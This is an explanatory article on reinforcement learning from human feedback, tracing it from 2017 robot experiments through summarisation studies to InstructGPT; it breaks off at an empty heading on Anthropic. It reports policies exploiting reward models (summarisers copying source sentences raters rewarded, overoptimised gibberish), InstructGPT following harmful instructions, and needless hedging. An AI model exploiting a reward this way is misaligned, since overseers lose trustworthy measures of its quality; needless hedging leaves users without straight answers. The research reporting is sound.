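# Reinforcement learning from human feedback: from preference comparisons to expert-written training data

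## What post-training adds to a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training an AI model on people's judgements of its output. Raters compare the model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the first model is then trained to produce outputs that the second scores highly. Researchers applied the method to video games and simulated robots in 2017, and it became widely known in late 2022, when OpenAI said that it had used RLHF to train ChatGPT. Developers now use it alongside other human-made training data, including written answers, ratings of individual steps in a solution, grading criteria and simulated workplaces. Specialists in the relevant fields produce much of this data.

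A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to each possible next token. It writes by picking one, adding it to the text and repeating. In pretraining, the first stage of training, which is much larger than post-training, developers train the model to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code. This produces a base model. Post-training is everything they do afterwards to turn the base model into a usable assistant or agent.

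### What a base model does with a question

A base model treats a question as text to continue. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base. The prompt is an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model supplies the right name, George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organisations, a treaty on plant varieties and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, gives Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stops. The base model had the fact but no particular tendency to treat the line as a question, answer it and finish.

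A language model without post-training sometimes doesn't answer a request at all. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, a post-trained version of GPT-3, gives an example. Asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 wrote "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old", followed by similar requests about relativity, the big bang and evolution. This is a reasonable prediction, because a line like the user's could easily appear in a list of exercises on a web page, and the next line in such a list is most likely another exercise.

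Better prediction would not fix this, since a better predictor would only continue the list more convincingly. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, told Axios (*An AI to follow instructions*, 2022) that predicting the next word is very different from safely and effectively doing the user's task. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the InstructGPT paper, calls the pretraining objective "misaligned" for this reason. Users could get GPT-3 to answer with a carefully built prompt, such as one that opens with a few questions and answers, which makes an answer the likely continuation. Post-training makes answering the default, though the contrast has since softened. Lambert notes in *Lecture 1* of the course accompanying his book that newer base models are more flexible, thanks to better mixtures of data and extra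 training late in the process.

Lambert thinks that most of a finished model's potential lies in the base model and that post-training draws it out. His example is OLMoE, a small open model from the Allen Institute, whose average on popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48 between two versions that shared most of their pretraining. A benchmark average can't show whether this large gain came from drawing out existing ability or teaching new ability.

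### Learning from written answers

Researchers call the language model under training the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning. It means a rule that gives each possible response a probability, and π(y | x) stands for the probability of response y to prompt x. A *demonstration* is a response that a person writes for the policy to imitate. Training on demonstrations is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and it minimises this loss, summed over the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on of each demonstration:

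SFT loss = − Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Each term in the sum is small when the policy already assigned a high probability to the token that the person wrote. With natural logarithms, a token at probability 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss and a token at probability 0.1 adds 2.30, so low-probability tokens have the most effect on training. The loss is calculated as in pretraining, but on different text and only over the response, so the model is not trained to write the user's half of the conversation.

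The loss also penalizes a harmless synonym for the writer's word, sometimes more than a wrong date. The policy is trained on one acceptable response per prompt and no bad ones. Comparisons, by contrast, apply to whole responses and include one that the model should avoid.

### Turning choices into a score

A *preference comparison* is a person's judgement of which of two responses to the same prompt is better. Reinforcement learning cannot use that judgement directly because it requires a *reward*, a number that measures how good an action was. Training then makes well-rewarded actions more probable. Since an explanation of the moon landing has no built-in score, as a video game does, developers train a *reward model*, a network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs one number. Ouyang and colleagues built theirs from a fine-tuned language model by removing the last layer, which chooses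 tokens, and training the rest to produce a score.

The bridge from choices to numbers is a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses, the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compare this with the Elo ratings of chess, where the gap between two players' points predicts how often one beats the other. Chess players earn their points in games. A reward model has to produce scores for responses that nobody has ever compared, so it learns from recorded choices by minimising

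reward-model loss = − log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose the reward model gives response A a score of 1.2 and response B a score of 0.2. The gap is 1.0, so the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is σ(1.0), or about 73%. If the rater chose A, the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31, and training pushes the scores slightly further apart. If the rater chose B, the loss is about 1.31, and training pulls the scores together with a gradient about 2.7 times as large.

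Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same 73%. Comparisons can identify only differences between rewards, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) stress in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey that shares its main title with Lambert's book. A score of 1.2 has no meaning alone, so it doesn't show that the answer is good, or even true. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by convention, shifting all scores so that the human demonstrations averaged zero.

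### Training against the score

In the last stage, the policy generates responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the probability of those that scored well. Without further constraints, this process goes wrong because the reward model is trained on a limited set of comparisons and only approximates what raters want. A policy optimised hard enough against the reward model may produce text that scores well but reads badly. *Overoptimisation* means raising the measured reward past the point where real quality begins to fall.

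The usual guard is a charge for moving away from the model that the policy started as, usually the SFT model. With π₀ for that starting model, the policy maximises

objective = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

E[r(x, y)] is the average score of the policy's responses. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it equals the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over responses that the policy generates. The developer chooses β, which sets how strongly the objective penalizes divergence from π₀. A single response therefore contributes its score minus β times the logarithm of the factor by which it has become more likely.

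Suppose the starting model gave response A, which has a score of 1.2, a probability of 1%, and the policy now gives it 20%. The probability has grown by a factor of 20, whose natural logarithm is 3.0. With β at 0.1, the penalty is 0.3 and the net reward is 0.9. Response B has a score of 0.2 and an unchanged probability, so it has no penalty and its net reward is 0.2. The policy therefore still gains by moving probability from B to A. If β is raised to 0.4, A's penalty becomes 1.2 and its net reward falls to zero. B then has the higher net reward, and training moves some of the probability back.

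With these numbers, the two responses have equal net rewards at a β of about 0.33. In general, the penalty forbids no response, and a high enough score can outweigh the penalty for a large shift. But it prevents a slightly higher score from shifting the model heavily towards one kind of response. The penalty doesn't take quality into account, so it discourages changes to any bad habits the starting model had, along with everything else.

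### Why people judged before they wrote

Comparisons are a less direct way to teach than writing down the right answer, but they help when people cannot show what they want, as was often the case in the 2017 work by Christiano and colleagues. They were training simulated robots, and nobody can easily demonstrate how to move a body with many joints and an inhuman shape. But a person can watch two short clips and say which comes closer to the desired behavior. In some of the tasks, people also found comparing clips easier than scoring each one.

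The researchers also could not just write a formula for the goal. In their example of a robot that scrambles an egg, the reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple approximation will often produce behaviour that satisfies the formula but fails at the task. Helpfulness in a chatbot is at least as hard to define. Liu and colleagues add that qualities such as tone, politeness or creativity have no single correct response, and that good demonstrations are slow and expensive to collect.

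In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) made it an explicit assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. This matters because a model that copies demonstrations will not usually get far beyond the people who wrote them, whereas a person who can recognise good work can train a model to do things they cannot. They note an exception for yes-or-no questions, where judging an answer is as hard as giving one, although also asking for an explanation tends to restore the judge's advantage. The assumption also looks weaker wherever checking takes as much knowledge as writing, as with a long proof that has one bad line.

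Comparisons are easier to produce than demonstrations, but they carry less information. A demonstration specifies every token of a response, while a comparison records only which of two responses the rater preferred. Lambert points out that both responses may be wrong and the rater still has to prefer one. Comparisons are also of little use until the model can produce responses worth comparing, so chatbot makers have generally used demonstrations first and then comparisons.

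### One scale for everybody

The Bradley–Terry formula assumes that each response has one underlying strength and that choices are noisy measurements of it. When developers fit it to the pooled choices of many people, they in effect assume that the raters share a single scale and that their disagreements are error. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random.

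Raters often disagree, however. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, and some of their disagreement was surely a matter of taste. Suppose that 60% of raters always choose the shorter of two answers and 40% always choose the longer. The best-fitting reward gap is then about 0.4 in favour of the shorter answer. The gap would be the same if every rater picked the shorter answer 60% of the time. The policy will lean towards short answers in both cases, but in the first, 40% of people get a model that suits them less.

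John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1947 that a utility function, which gives each option a single number, can represent a person's preferences if those preferences obey a few axioms. One axiom is that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, argues that essentially none of the conditions hold in RLHF, because preferences change while people label, depend on how the choice is framed, and can be circular, in which case no set of scores fits them. Combining different people's preferences adds another problem. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no voting rule can combine individual rankings into a collective one and still meet a few basic fairness criteria. Some theorists reply that this result is no longer an obstacle if one can compare the strength of different people's preferences, but a simple choice between two responses does not record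 strength.

The practical defence is that the fit works tolerably well. Ouyang and colleagues split their raters into five groups and trained reward models on four at a time. The models predicted the choices of the group left out 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. The raters evidently had much in common, but they had all passed the same screening test, so the result is weak evidence about the wider public. Ouyang and colleagues claim only to match the preferences of a specific group, mostly their raters and researchers. Leike and colleagues had left the question of whose preferences to use outside their scope and considered one agent with one user, whereas a commercial chatbot serves a great many users with one reward model or a handful.

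Developers have since added other kinds of human data to demonstrations and comparisons, and they may use several kinds to train one model. A *step label* is a mark on one step of a worked solution. A *rubric* is a weighted list of criteria, written for one task, that a human or a model uses to grade a response. An *RL environment* is simulated software with tasks and a grader, where a model practises by trial and error.

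| Kind of data | Who makes it | Signal the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | A rater, who picks the better of two responses | One score for the whole response, from a reward model fitted to such choices |
| Demonstration | A rater or a domain expert, who writes the response | A target for every token |
| Step label | A rater who knows the subject, and marks each step as correct, neutral or incorrect | A score at the end of each step, from a reward model fitted to the marks |
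| Rubric | A domain expert, who writes and weights the criteria | One score for the response, added up from the criteria it meets |
| Environment | Engineers and domain experts, who build the software, the tasks and the grader | A reward for the outcome of a series of actions |

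## 2017–2021: Learning a reward from pairwise choices

Between 2017 and 2020, three experiments extended the use of preference comparisons from simulated robots to written summaries. In each, researchers collected comparisons, fitted a reward model to them and trained the policy against that model, then repeated the process with comparisons of the improved policy's behaviour.

### Clips of robots and video games

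Christiano and colleagues tried the loop on eight simulated robotics tasks, such as making a one-legged robot hop to the right, and on seven Atari games. Each has a built-in score, which they hid from the policy and used only to check the results. They blacked out the score display in the games and kept the robot simulations running after a robot fell over, since an early ending would have revealed that falling is bad.

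The parts of the loop ran at the same time. While the policy trained, the system cut pairs of one- to two-second clips from its recent behaviour and sent them to a person. The person picked the better clip, declared a tie, or answered "can't tell", and the system discarded pairs with that last answer. The reward model trained on the choices so far, and the policy kept training on the updated scores. The reward model scored each moment separately and added up the scores for each clip before applying the Bradley–Terry formula, so with enough choices it could learn which moments in a clip were good.

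A policy may need thousands of hours of practice, and people judged less than 1% of it, so it mattered which clips they saw. The researchers trained three reward models, each on a different random sample of the choices. The system drew about ten times as many candidate pairs as it would show to people, had all three models predict the winner of each, and kept the pairs on which the predictions differed most. The idea is that a person's answer is most informative where the predictions are uncertain. Christiano and colleagues call this rule crude, and in some tasks picking pairs at random worked better.

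Policies trained on 700 human choices per robotics task nearly matched policies trained on the true score. Contractors spent three to five seconds on each choice. The games were harder, even with 5,500 choices each. In Qbert the policy never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. But in Enduro, a racing game, training on human choices worked better than training on the built-in score. A policy rarely overtakes another car by chance, so it learns little from the score, whereas people rewarded any progress towards overtaking. The researchers ran each task only once with human choices, so small differences in these results mean little.

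Those tasks test whether comparisons can recover a goal that somebody had already programmed. The researchers also used comparisons to teach behaviors without writing a formula to score them. They taught the one-legged robot to do backflips and land upright, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time. With another 800, they taught a two-legged robot to run on one leg. They showed these results in videos but did not measure them, and they made the comparisons themselves, so it is unclear how well the contractors would have done.

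Gathering all the comparisons at the start worked poorly, because the policy reached situations that the reward model had never seen as it improved. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and the rallies repeated the same moves forever. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to keep comparing throughout training. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, a 2018 follow-up by Ibarz and colleagues, also used human demonstrations. It started the agent on them and treated each one as better than anything the agent did, according to the survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019).

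### How PPO updates the policy

The two later experiments trained language models with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) had developed on simulated robots and Atari games in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. In a language model, each token counts as an action, but the reward model scores only the finished response, so PPO has to estimate how much each token contributed to the score.

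In each round of training, the policy generates a batch of responses and the reward model scores them. Another network, the value function, predicts the final score from the response up to a given token. The *advantage* of a token is roughly the final score minus this prediction. If the value function predicted 0.5 and the response scored 0.8, the advantage is about 0.3, and training makes the token more likely. With a prediction of 1.2, the same score would make the token less likely. Training can therefore reinforce a mediocre response to a hard prompt if it scores higher than predicted.

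Writing and scoring a batch is expensive, so developers want to train on each one several times. But the batch shows how the old policy behaved, and repeated training can push the new policy so far that the batch is no longer a good guide. PPO limits this with the ratio between a token's new probability and its old one. For each token it maximises

min(ratio × advantage, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × advantage)

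where "clip" cuts the ratio off at the two limits and ε is a small number such as 0.2. Suppose that a token had a probability of 10% and a positive advantage. Raising it to 12% improves the objective, and raising it further gains nothing. With a negative advantage, the gain stops at 8%. The limit doesn't protect mistakes, however. If training accidentally pushes a good token down to 5%, the objective registers the full loss, and the next step can correct it.

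Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, using a scale where a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping. Without clipping or any other limit on policy updates, it averaged −0.39 because it scored far below the random policy on one task.

Clipping limits how much the policy changes in a single round, but each round starts from the new probabilities, so the policy can still move far from the starting model over many rounds. Developers therefore also use the KL penalty, which measures distance from the starting model. This setup is computationally heavy because it involves the policy, the value function, the reward model and a copy of the starting model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) describes RLHF as complex and often unstable, and proposes a simpler method that doesn't generate new responses during training.

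### Summarisers that copied

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the loop to GPT-2, an OpenAI language model with 774 million parameters. Reading a prompt takes time, so they had raters choose the best of four responses instead of the better of two. The Bradley–Terry formula extends easily to a choice among four. The raters worked through Scale AI, a data-labelling company.

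Two of the tasks concerned style. The model had to continue a book excerpt in a way that was either positive or vividly descriptive. After it was trained on about 5,000 choices, raters preferred its continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for positive text and 86% for descriptive text. Training on 20,000 choices did no better. In one excerpt, three people walk up to a police counter. In the trained model's continuation, the constable stands up and smiles, obviously pleased to see them.

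As a substitute for human judgement, the researchers also trained a policy against a classifier that had learned to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones. Raters preferred the policy trained on human choices 77% of the time, which suggests that happiness in a story differs from satisfaction with a purchase. The method may have needed few human choices because of what GPT-2 had already learned, since earlier work had shown that language models can pick up sentiment from a few labelled examples.

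The summarisation experiments, which used news articles and Reddit posts, went differently. Reddit users often add their own short summary to a post, marked "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read). After the model was trained on 60,000 choices, raters preferred its summary to the human-written one for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the articles. This rightly worried Ziegler and colleagues, because the model copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% of the time on news. A rule that copied the first three sentences of every text beat the trained model on 55% of posts and 60% of articles.

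Raters had a sensible reason to reward copying, because their instructions told them to penalise inaccuracy and didn't mention copying, and a copied sentence is usually true. When the researchers checked 30 summaries of Reddit posts and 30 of articles from each model, the copying model was accurate on 26 posts and 29 articles. A model trained only to imitate human summaries was accurate on 8 posts and 19 articles, often because it swapped people's names. Training that second model further on the raters' choices cut copying to 6% for posts and 30% for articles, but accuracy stayed low and raters preferred the copying model.

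Accuracy doesn't explain why raters also preferred copies to summaries written by people. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some raters mainly checked for copied sentences because this is quick. The agreement figures fit that suspicion, though the samples were small. When choosing the best of four summaries of a Reddit post, two raters agreed 46% of the time and two researchers agreed 61% of the time, but a rater and a researcher agreed only 38% of the time. Chance agreement would be 25%. A habit that many raters share doesn't average out as noise would, so the reward model learns it and the policy then exploits it. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for these methods, likewise warns that failing to model raters' systematic biases can lead to poor estimates of what they want.

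Ziegler and colleagues applied the lesson from Pong and gathered choices continuously during training. Raters preferred the resulting Reddit summaries 64% of the time over those from a model trained only on choices collected at the start. But continuous collection made careless raters harder to catch in time, because the reward model might already have trained on a rater's choices before anyone identified the problem. The researchers decided to collect data in large batches in future.

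They also report that a code change accidentally reversed the sign of the reward, which trained the policy to produce what raters liked least. This would normally produce gibberish, but the bug also reversed the KL penalty, so the text stayed fluent. Because the instructions told raters to mark down sexually explicit text, the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep during the run and found the problem only after it had finished.

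### Closer supervision of the raters

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) returned to the Reddit posts with larger models, of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, and about 65,000 pairwise comparisons of summaries. They put much of their effort into training and managing the raters. The researchers first did many comparisons themselves. They then gave new raters paid training, showing them which summary the researchers had chosen and why, and kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. They paid raters by the hour, answered their questions in a shared chat room and dismissed the weakest performers.

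Raters read each post's summary before the post itself and wrote down what they took the summary to mean, because someone who has just read a post will understand even a confusing summary of it.

On a sample of comparisons, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Training had taught the raters to apply the researchers' standard about as well as the researchers did, but these agreement rates don't measure whether the standard was good.

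The main test was how often raters preferred a model's summary to the Reddit user's own. They preferred the summaries of the 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large trained only to imitate the users' summaries. The 6.7-billion-parameter model trained with feedback did better than both. Correcting for the greater length of its summaries lowered its rate by about five percentage points, to about 65%. Raters gave the top score to 45% of its summaries and 23% of the users' own.

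Beating the human summaries is a smaller achievement than it sounds, because they were lines that people had typed under their own posts. A model trained to imitate them learns from the careless ones as well as the good ones. A fairer comparison would have been with a model trained on excellent summaries, written by the same raters in the thousands of hours they spent comparing. Stiennon and colleagues didn't build one because of the cost. Their result therefore shows that training on paid comparisons works better than imitating existing summaries, but leaves open whether it works better than imitating summaries that people were paid to write.

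The improvement over the 2019 results cannot be credited to better raters alone, because the new models were also larger and training began from a model that had already learned to imitate human summaries. Starting from such a model had also reduced copying in the earlier study.

There is a stronger case against relying on a formula such as ROUGE, a standard automatic measure that scores a summary by the words it shares with a reference summary. When raters compared two summaries from the imitating model, ROUGE agreed with their choice about 57% of the time. For summaries from the model trained with human feedback, this fell to about 50%, no better than chance, while the reward model still agreed with raters 62% of the time.

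Stiennon and colleagues then gave the Reddit models news articles, with no further training. Raters scored the summaries from 1 to 7:

| Source of the news summary | Average quality | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7B model, imitation of Reddit summaries | 4.41 | 127 |
| 6.7B model, human feedback on Reddit summaries | 5.25 | 175 |
| 6.7B model, imitation of news summaries | 5.40 | 300 |
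| Human-written news summaries | 5.54 | 314 |
| T5, a larger model trained on news summaries | 5.92 | 316 |
| First three sentences of the article | 6.23 | 475 |

The model's training on Reddit with human feedback evidently carried over to other text. Its summaries were rated close to those of a model trained on news, although they were little more than half as long and raters tended to favour longer ones.

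Raters again preferred the article's first three sentences, so the researchers looked at the 20 cases, out of 143, where raters had favoured them most strongly over the human summary. In 13 the human summary left out a key point, and in 10 it included information that wasn't in the article. The human summaries were highlights from the news sites, often written for readers who had already seen the headline. The raters' preference was therefore sensible, and some of the 2019 raters' preference for summaries copied from news articles may have been too.

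The reward model was biased towards longer summaries. When a person improved a summary by shortening it, the model favoured the new version less often than other people did. When the researchers optimised much harder against an earlier version of the reward model, the summaries got worse, and raters' preferences eventually ran opposite to the model's scores. For one Reddit post, the user's own summary described a password left saved on a work computer and a replacement who now watched Netflix all day, while the overoptimised summary began "employee stubbornly postponees replacement citing personal reasons".

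### Goals that nobody can write down

All three groups had a safety motive. Christiano and colleagues wanted powerful systems to serve complex human values instead of whatever simple goal a programmer could specify. Ziegler and colleagues also saw learning preferences about text as a step towards proposals that depend on natural language, such as debate, in which models argue and a person judges. Stiennon and colleagues noted that a bad summary is easy to notice and does little harm, but they expected more capable systems to make subtler and more serious mistakes. They hoped eventually to train models to help people judge work that is too difficult to check alone.

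None of the experiments tested that hope. The raters could see everything they needed, whether two short clips or a post of a few hundred words. The goals were also easier to write down than the motive suggests. Contractors judging the hopping robot were told to favour movement to the right, then height. Those judging summaries had a list of qualities, with the most important first. People could describe these goals to one another, but it was hard to turn the descriptions into something a computer could calculate. The reward model was valuable here because, once trained on about 65,000 human comparisons, it could score a million practice summaries.

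Each policy still did only one task, and the move from Reddit posts to news articles changed only the material being summarised. Nobody had shown that a single reward model could judge explanations, poems and code, or that a policy could follow instructions it had not been trained on. Stiennon and colleagues thought the method would suit dialogue and question answering, but training their larger model had already taken about 320 GPU-days, equivalent to running one graphics processor for 320 days. People broadly agree on what makes a good summary, so researchers could set the standard and train raters to apply it. For tasks where people disagree about the right behaviour, Stiennon and colleagues thought that approach would probably be inappropriate, and recommended hiring raters from the groups the technology affects.

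## 2022: InstructGPT and the first assistants

For InstructGPT, OpenAI applied the method it had used for summaries to almost anything its customers might type, including requests for stories, advertisements, translations and career advice. Ouyang and colleagues described the result in March 2022. Anthropic, a rival AI company, published its own version a month later, and OpenAI released ChatGPT near the end of the year.

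### Where the prompts and answers came from

The researchers needed instructions to train on, but people rarely sent plain instructions to GPT-3, so the raters wrote the first prompts and their answers. In early 2021 OpenAI gave customers a test version of a model trained on those answers. Most later prompts came from people trying out such models on the company's Playground page, where OpenAI notified them that it might train on what they typed. The researchers took at most about 200 prompts from each customer and tested the models on prompts from customers they had excluded from the training data.

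| Stage | Prompts written by raters | Prompts from customers | What raters added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 11,295 | 1,430 | A written response |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of four to nine responses |
| PPO | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing, since the reward model did the scoring |

The demonstrations were short, averaging 38 tokens for prompts the raters wrote and 88 for prompts from customers. Together, including those held back for validation, they total roughly 620,000 tokens, about as much text as a handful of novels. Many also repeated one instruction with different examples.

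Each ranking of four responses gave the researchers six pairs to compare, and each ranking of nine gave them 36. But those pairs overlap, because each response in a ranking of nine appears in eight of them. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass. They solved this by processing all the pairs from each prompt together. They used one 6-billion-parameter reward model for policies of every size, because training a 175-billion-parameter reward model was sometimes unstable.

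OpenAI found its 40 or so raters through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI. Candidates took a test in which they flagged sensitive text, ranked responses and wrote answers to delicate prompts. They also said which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. The researchers looked for about 75% agreement with their own labels and an average of 6 out of 7 for the written answers. They hired a second group without screening, only to check the results. These raters agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened raters, so the test evidently didn't select for consensus. The unscreened raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the screened raters did.

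Training the largest SFT and RLHF models together took less than 2% as much computing as pretraining GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues report 4.9 petaflop/s-days for the SFT model and 60 for the RLHF model, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3. A petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a machine performing a million billion operations per second. These figures leave out experimental runs and the raters' time, but the researchers say that the cost including both was a fraction of GPT-3's.

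### What each stage added

The researchers compared four versions of the 175-billion-parameter model: GPT-3 alone, GPT-3 with a prefix of examples to make it follow instructions, the SFT model, and InstructGPT, which added RLHF to the SFT model. To choose the prefix, two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for good ones, and the team used the one with the highest reward-model score. Raters liked InstructGPT best, followed by the SFT model, GPT-3 with the prefix, and GPT-3 alone.

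InstructGPT beat plain GPT-3 in 85% of direct comparisons, GPT-3 with the prefix in 71%, and the SFT model in about 73%. The last two figures are too close, given their margins of error, to show whether the prefix or the demonstrations helped more. The ranking of those two models comes from testing each against the same opponent.

The 73% is the most useful number here because it isolates the effect of the training that came after the demonstrations. It doesn't show that a comparison is more useful than a demonstration, though, because the SFT model had learned from about 13,000 short answers, while InstructGPT had also learned from rankings on 33,000 further prompts. Ouyang and colleagues didn't test how much the SFT model would have improved if they had spent the same money on more or better demonstrations.

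To test whether any large set of instructions would do, OpenAI also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections, FLAN and T0, which recast standard language-processing datasets as instructions. Each of these models won less than 30% of its comparisons with the SFT model, which was trained on about one-eightieth as many examples. The SFT model's examples more closely resembled real use. Public datasets mostly contain tasks that a computer can grade, such as classification and questions with short answers. These tasks made up about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up 57%.

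Some of what the model learned also carried over to requests that the raters had hardly covered. More than 96% of the data was in English, but when the researchers asked in French for a story about a frog who travels to ancient Greece, InstructGPT wrote the story, while GPT-3 produced three more story prompts. InstructGPT also answered questions about computer code more reliably than GPT-3. The researchers chose these examples as illustrations and didn't measure how often the skill carried over. They also noticed that InstructGPT often replied in English to prompts in other languages.

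### A small model against a large one

The paper's best-known result is that raters preferred the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3 was given a prefix of examples.

This result supports only limited conclusions. "Preferred" means that a paid rater read someone else's prompt, inferred what that person probably wanted, and ranked the responses. The rater didn't have to use the response and couldn't see how it would be used. A model trained to follow instructions has a great advantage in such a test over one that may continue the prompt with more prompts.

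On tests of knowledge and reading, the large model was still well ahead. On HellaSwag, a test of picking the sensible continuation of a short scene, the small InstructGPT model scored 55% without worked examples and the large GPT-3 scored 78%. On SQuADv2, a set of questions about passages, they scored 45 and 64 out of 100. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the small InstructGPT model did slightly worse than even a GPT-3 of its own size. RLHF had made the small model much better at responding to a prompt as a request, but had not given it the large model's knowledge.

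Customers had written the prompts for this comparison for early InstructGPT models, which probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3, and the results didn't change much.

The larger InstructGPT models were more truthful than GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should come only from text in the prompt, raters found invented information in 21% of InstructGPT's responses and 41% of GPT-3's across model sizes. On TruthfulQA, InstructGPT gave true and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3.

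### Losses on benchmarks

RLHF also made the models worse at some tasks. Ouyang and colleagues call this an "alignment tax". They worried that if training a model to do what people want makes it less capable, developers have an incentive to skip the training.

These are scores for the 175-billion-parameter models, with worked examples in the prompt:

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT | RLHF | RLHF with pretraining updates |
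|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, questions about a passage | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, questions that need counting or sorting | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a continuation | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| RTE, whether a passage supports a conclusion | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 | 76.5 |

The last column shows the remedy, which was to keep doing some pretraining during RLHF. With γ for the weight on this extra term, the policy maximises

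objective = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) + γ · E[log π(text)]

where the last average runs over passages from GPT-3's original training data. The term is large when the policy assigns high probabilities to ordinary text, so an update that improves responses to customers but damages the prediction of web pages or books now has a cost. The researchers used eight pretraining passages for every practice response. Raters liked the resulting model about as much as the one without the extra term, and the name InstructGPT normally refers to this version.

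The researchers also tried strengthening the KL penalty, a simpler way to hold the policy near its starting point, on the 1.3-billion-parameter model. Even with β at 100 times its usual value, the performance losses on SQuADv2 and DROP remained, and the reward fell sharply. This is probably because the KL penalty applies only to responses to customers' prompts, so it does not directly preserve behaviour on other kinds of text, such as the long passages in a reading test.

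The remedy was incomplete. Without worked examples in the prompt, InstructGPT scored 15 on DROP, compared with 28 for GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues also warn that pretraining text contains bad behaviour, which training on that text may partly restore.

### What the raters were told to want

OpenAI's detailed instructions to raters changed between training and the final evaluations. Raters were told to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness in training, but usually to do the reverse in the final evaluations. Even then, they could favour a much more helpful response if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless and the stakes were not high, as they are in medical advice.

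Ouyang and colleagues say they care most about truthfulness and harmlessness, but they put helpfulness first in training because the alternative required deciding when a model should refuse a request, which they left for later. When told to be respectful, the resulting model, InstructGPT, produced about 25% fewer toxic responses than GPT-3. It did no better than GPT-3 without that instruction, and it was considerably more toxic than GPT-3 when told to be offensive. It also showed no significant improvement on two tests of social bias. Ouyang and colleagues say its greatest limitation may be that it follows instructions even when the result could be harmful.

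The evaluation instructions said that responses shouldn't assume "football" means American football. If a prompt asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the response should say that she didn't, and a reply that the matter is unclear would be misleading. In borderline cases, raters were to choose the response they would rather receive from a customer assistant helping them with the task.

InstructGPT hedged too much, and the researchers suspect this was because they had told raters to reward humility about what one knows. When asked what happens when somebody fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome, then listed factors such as the size and density of the cannonball.

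Several groups therefore influenced which responses the model was trained to give. Of the 19 raters who answered a survey about themselves, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. The raters applied standards that OpenAI's researchers had written. OpenAI's customers, whose prompts determined the subjects, were also a narrow group. For most of the project, OpenAI picked them from a waiting list first seeded with its own employees, which biased the group towards the employees' networks. To save money, OpenAI usually had only one rater judge each set of responses, so the data rarely shows where another person would have disagreed.

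### Anthropic's helpful and harmless assistant

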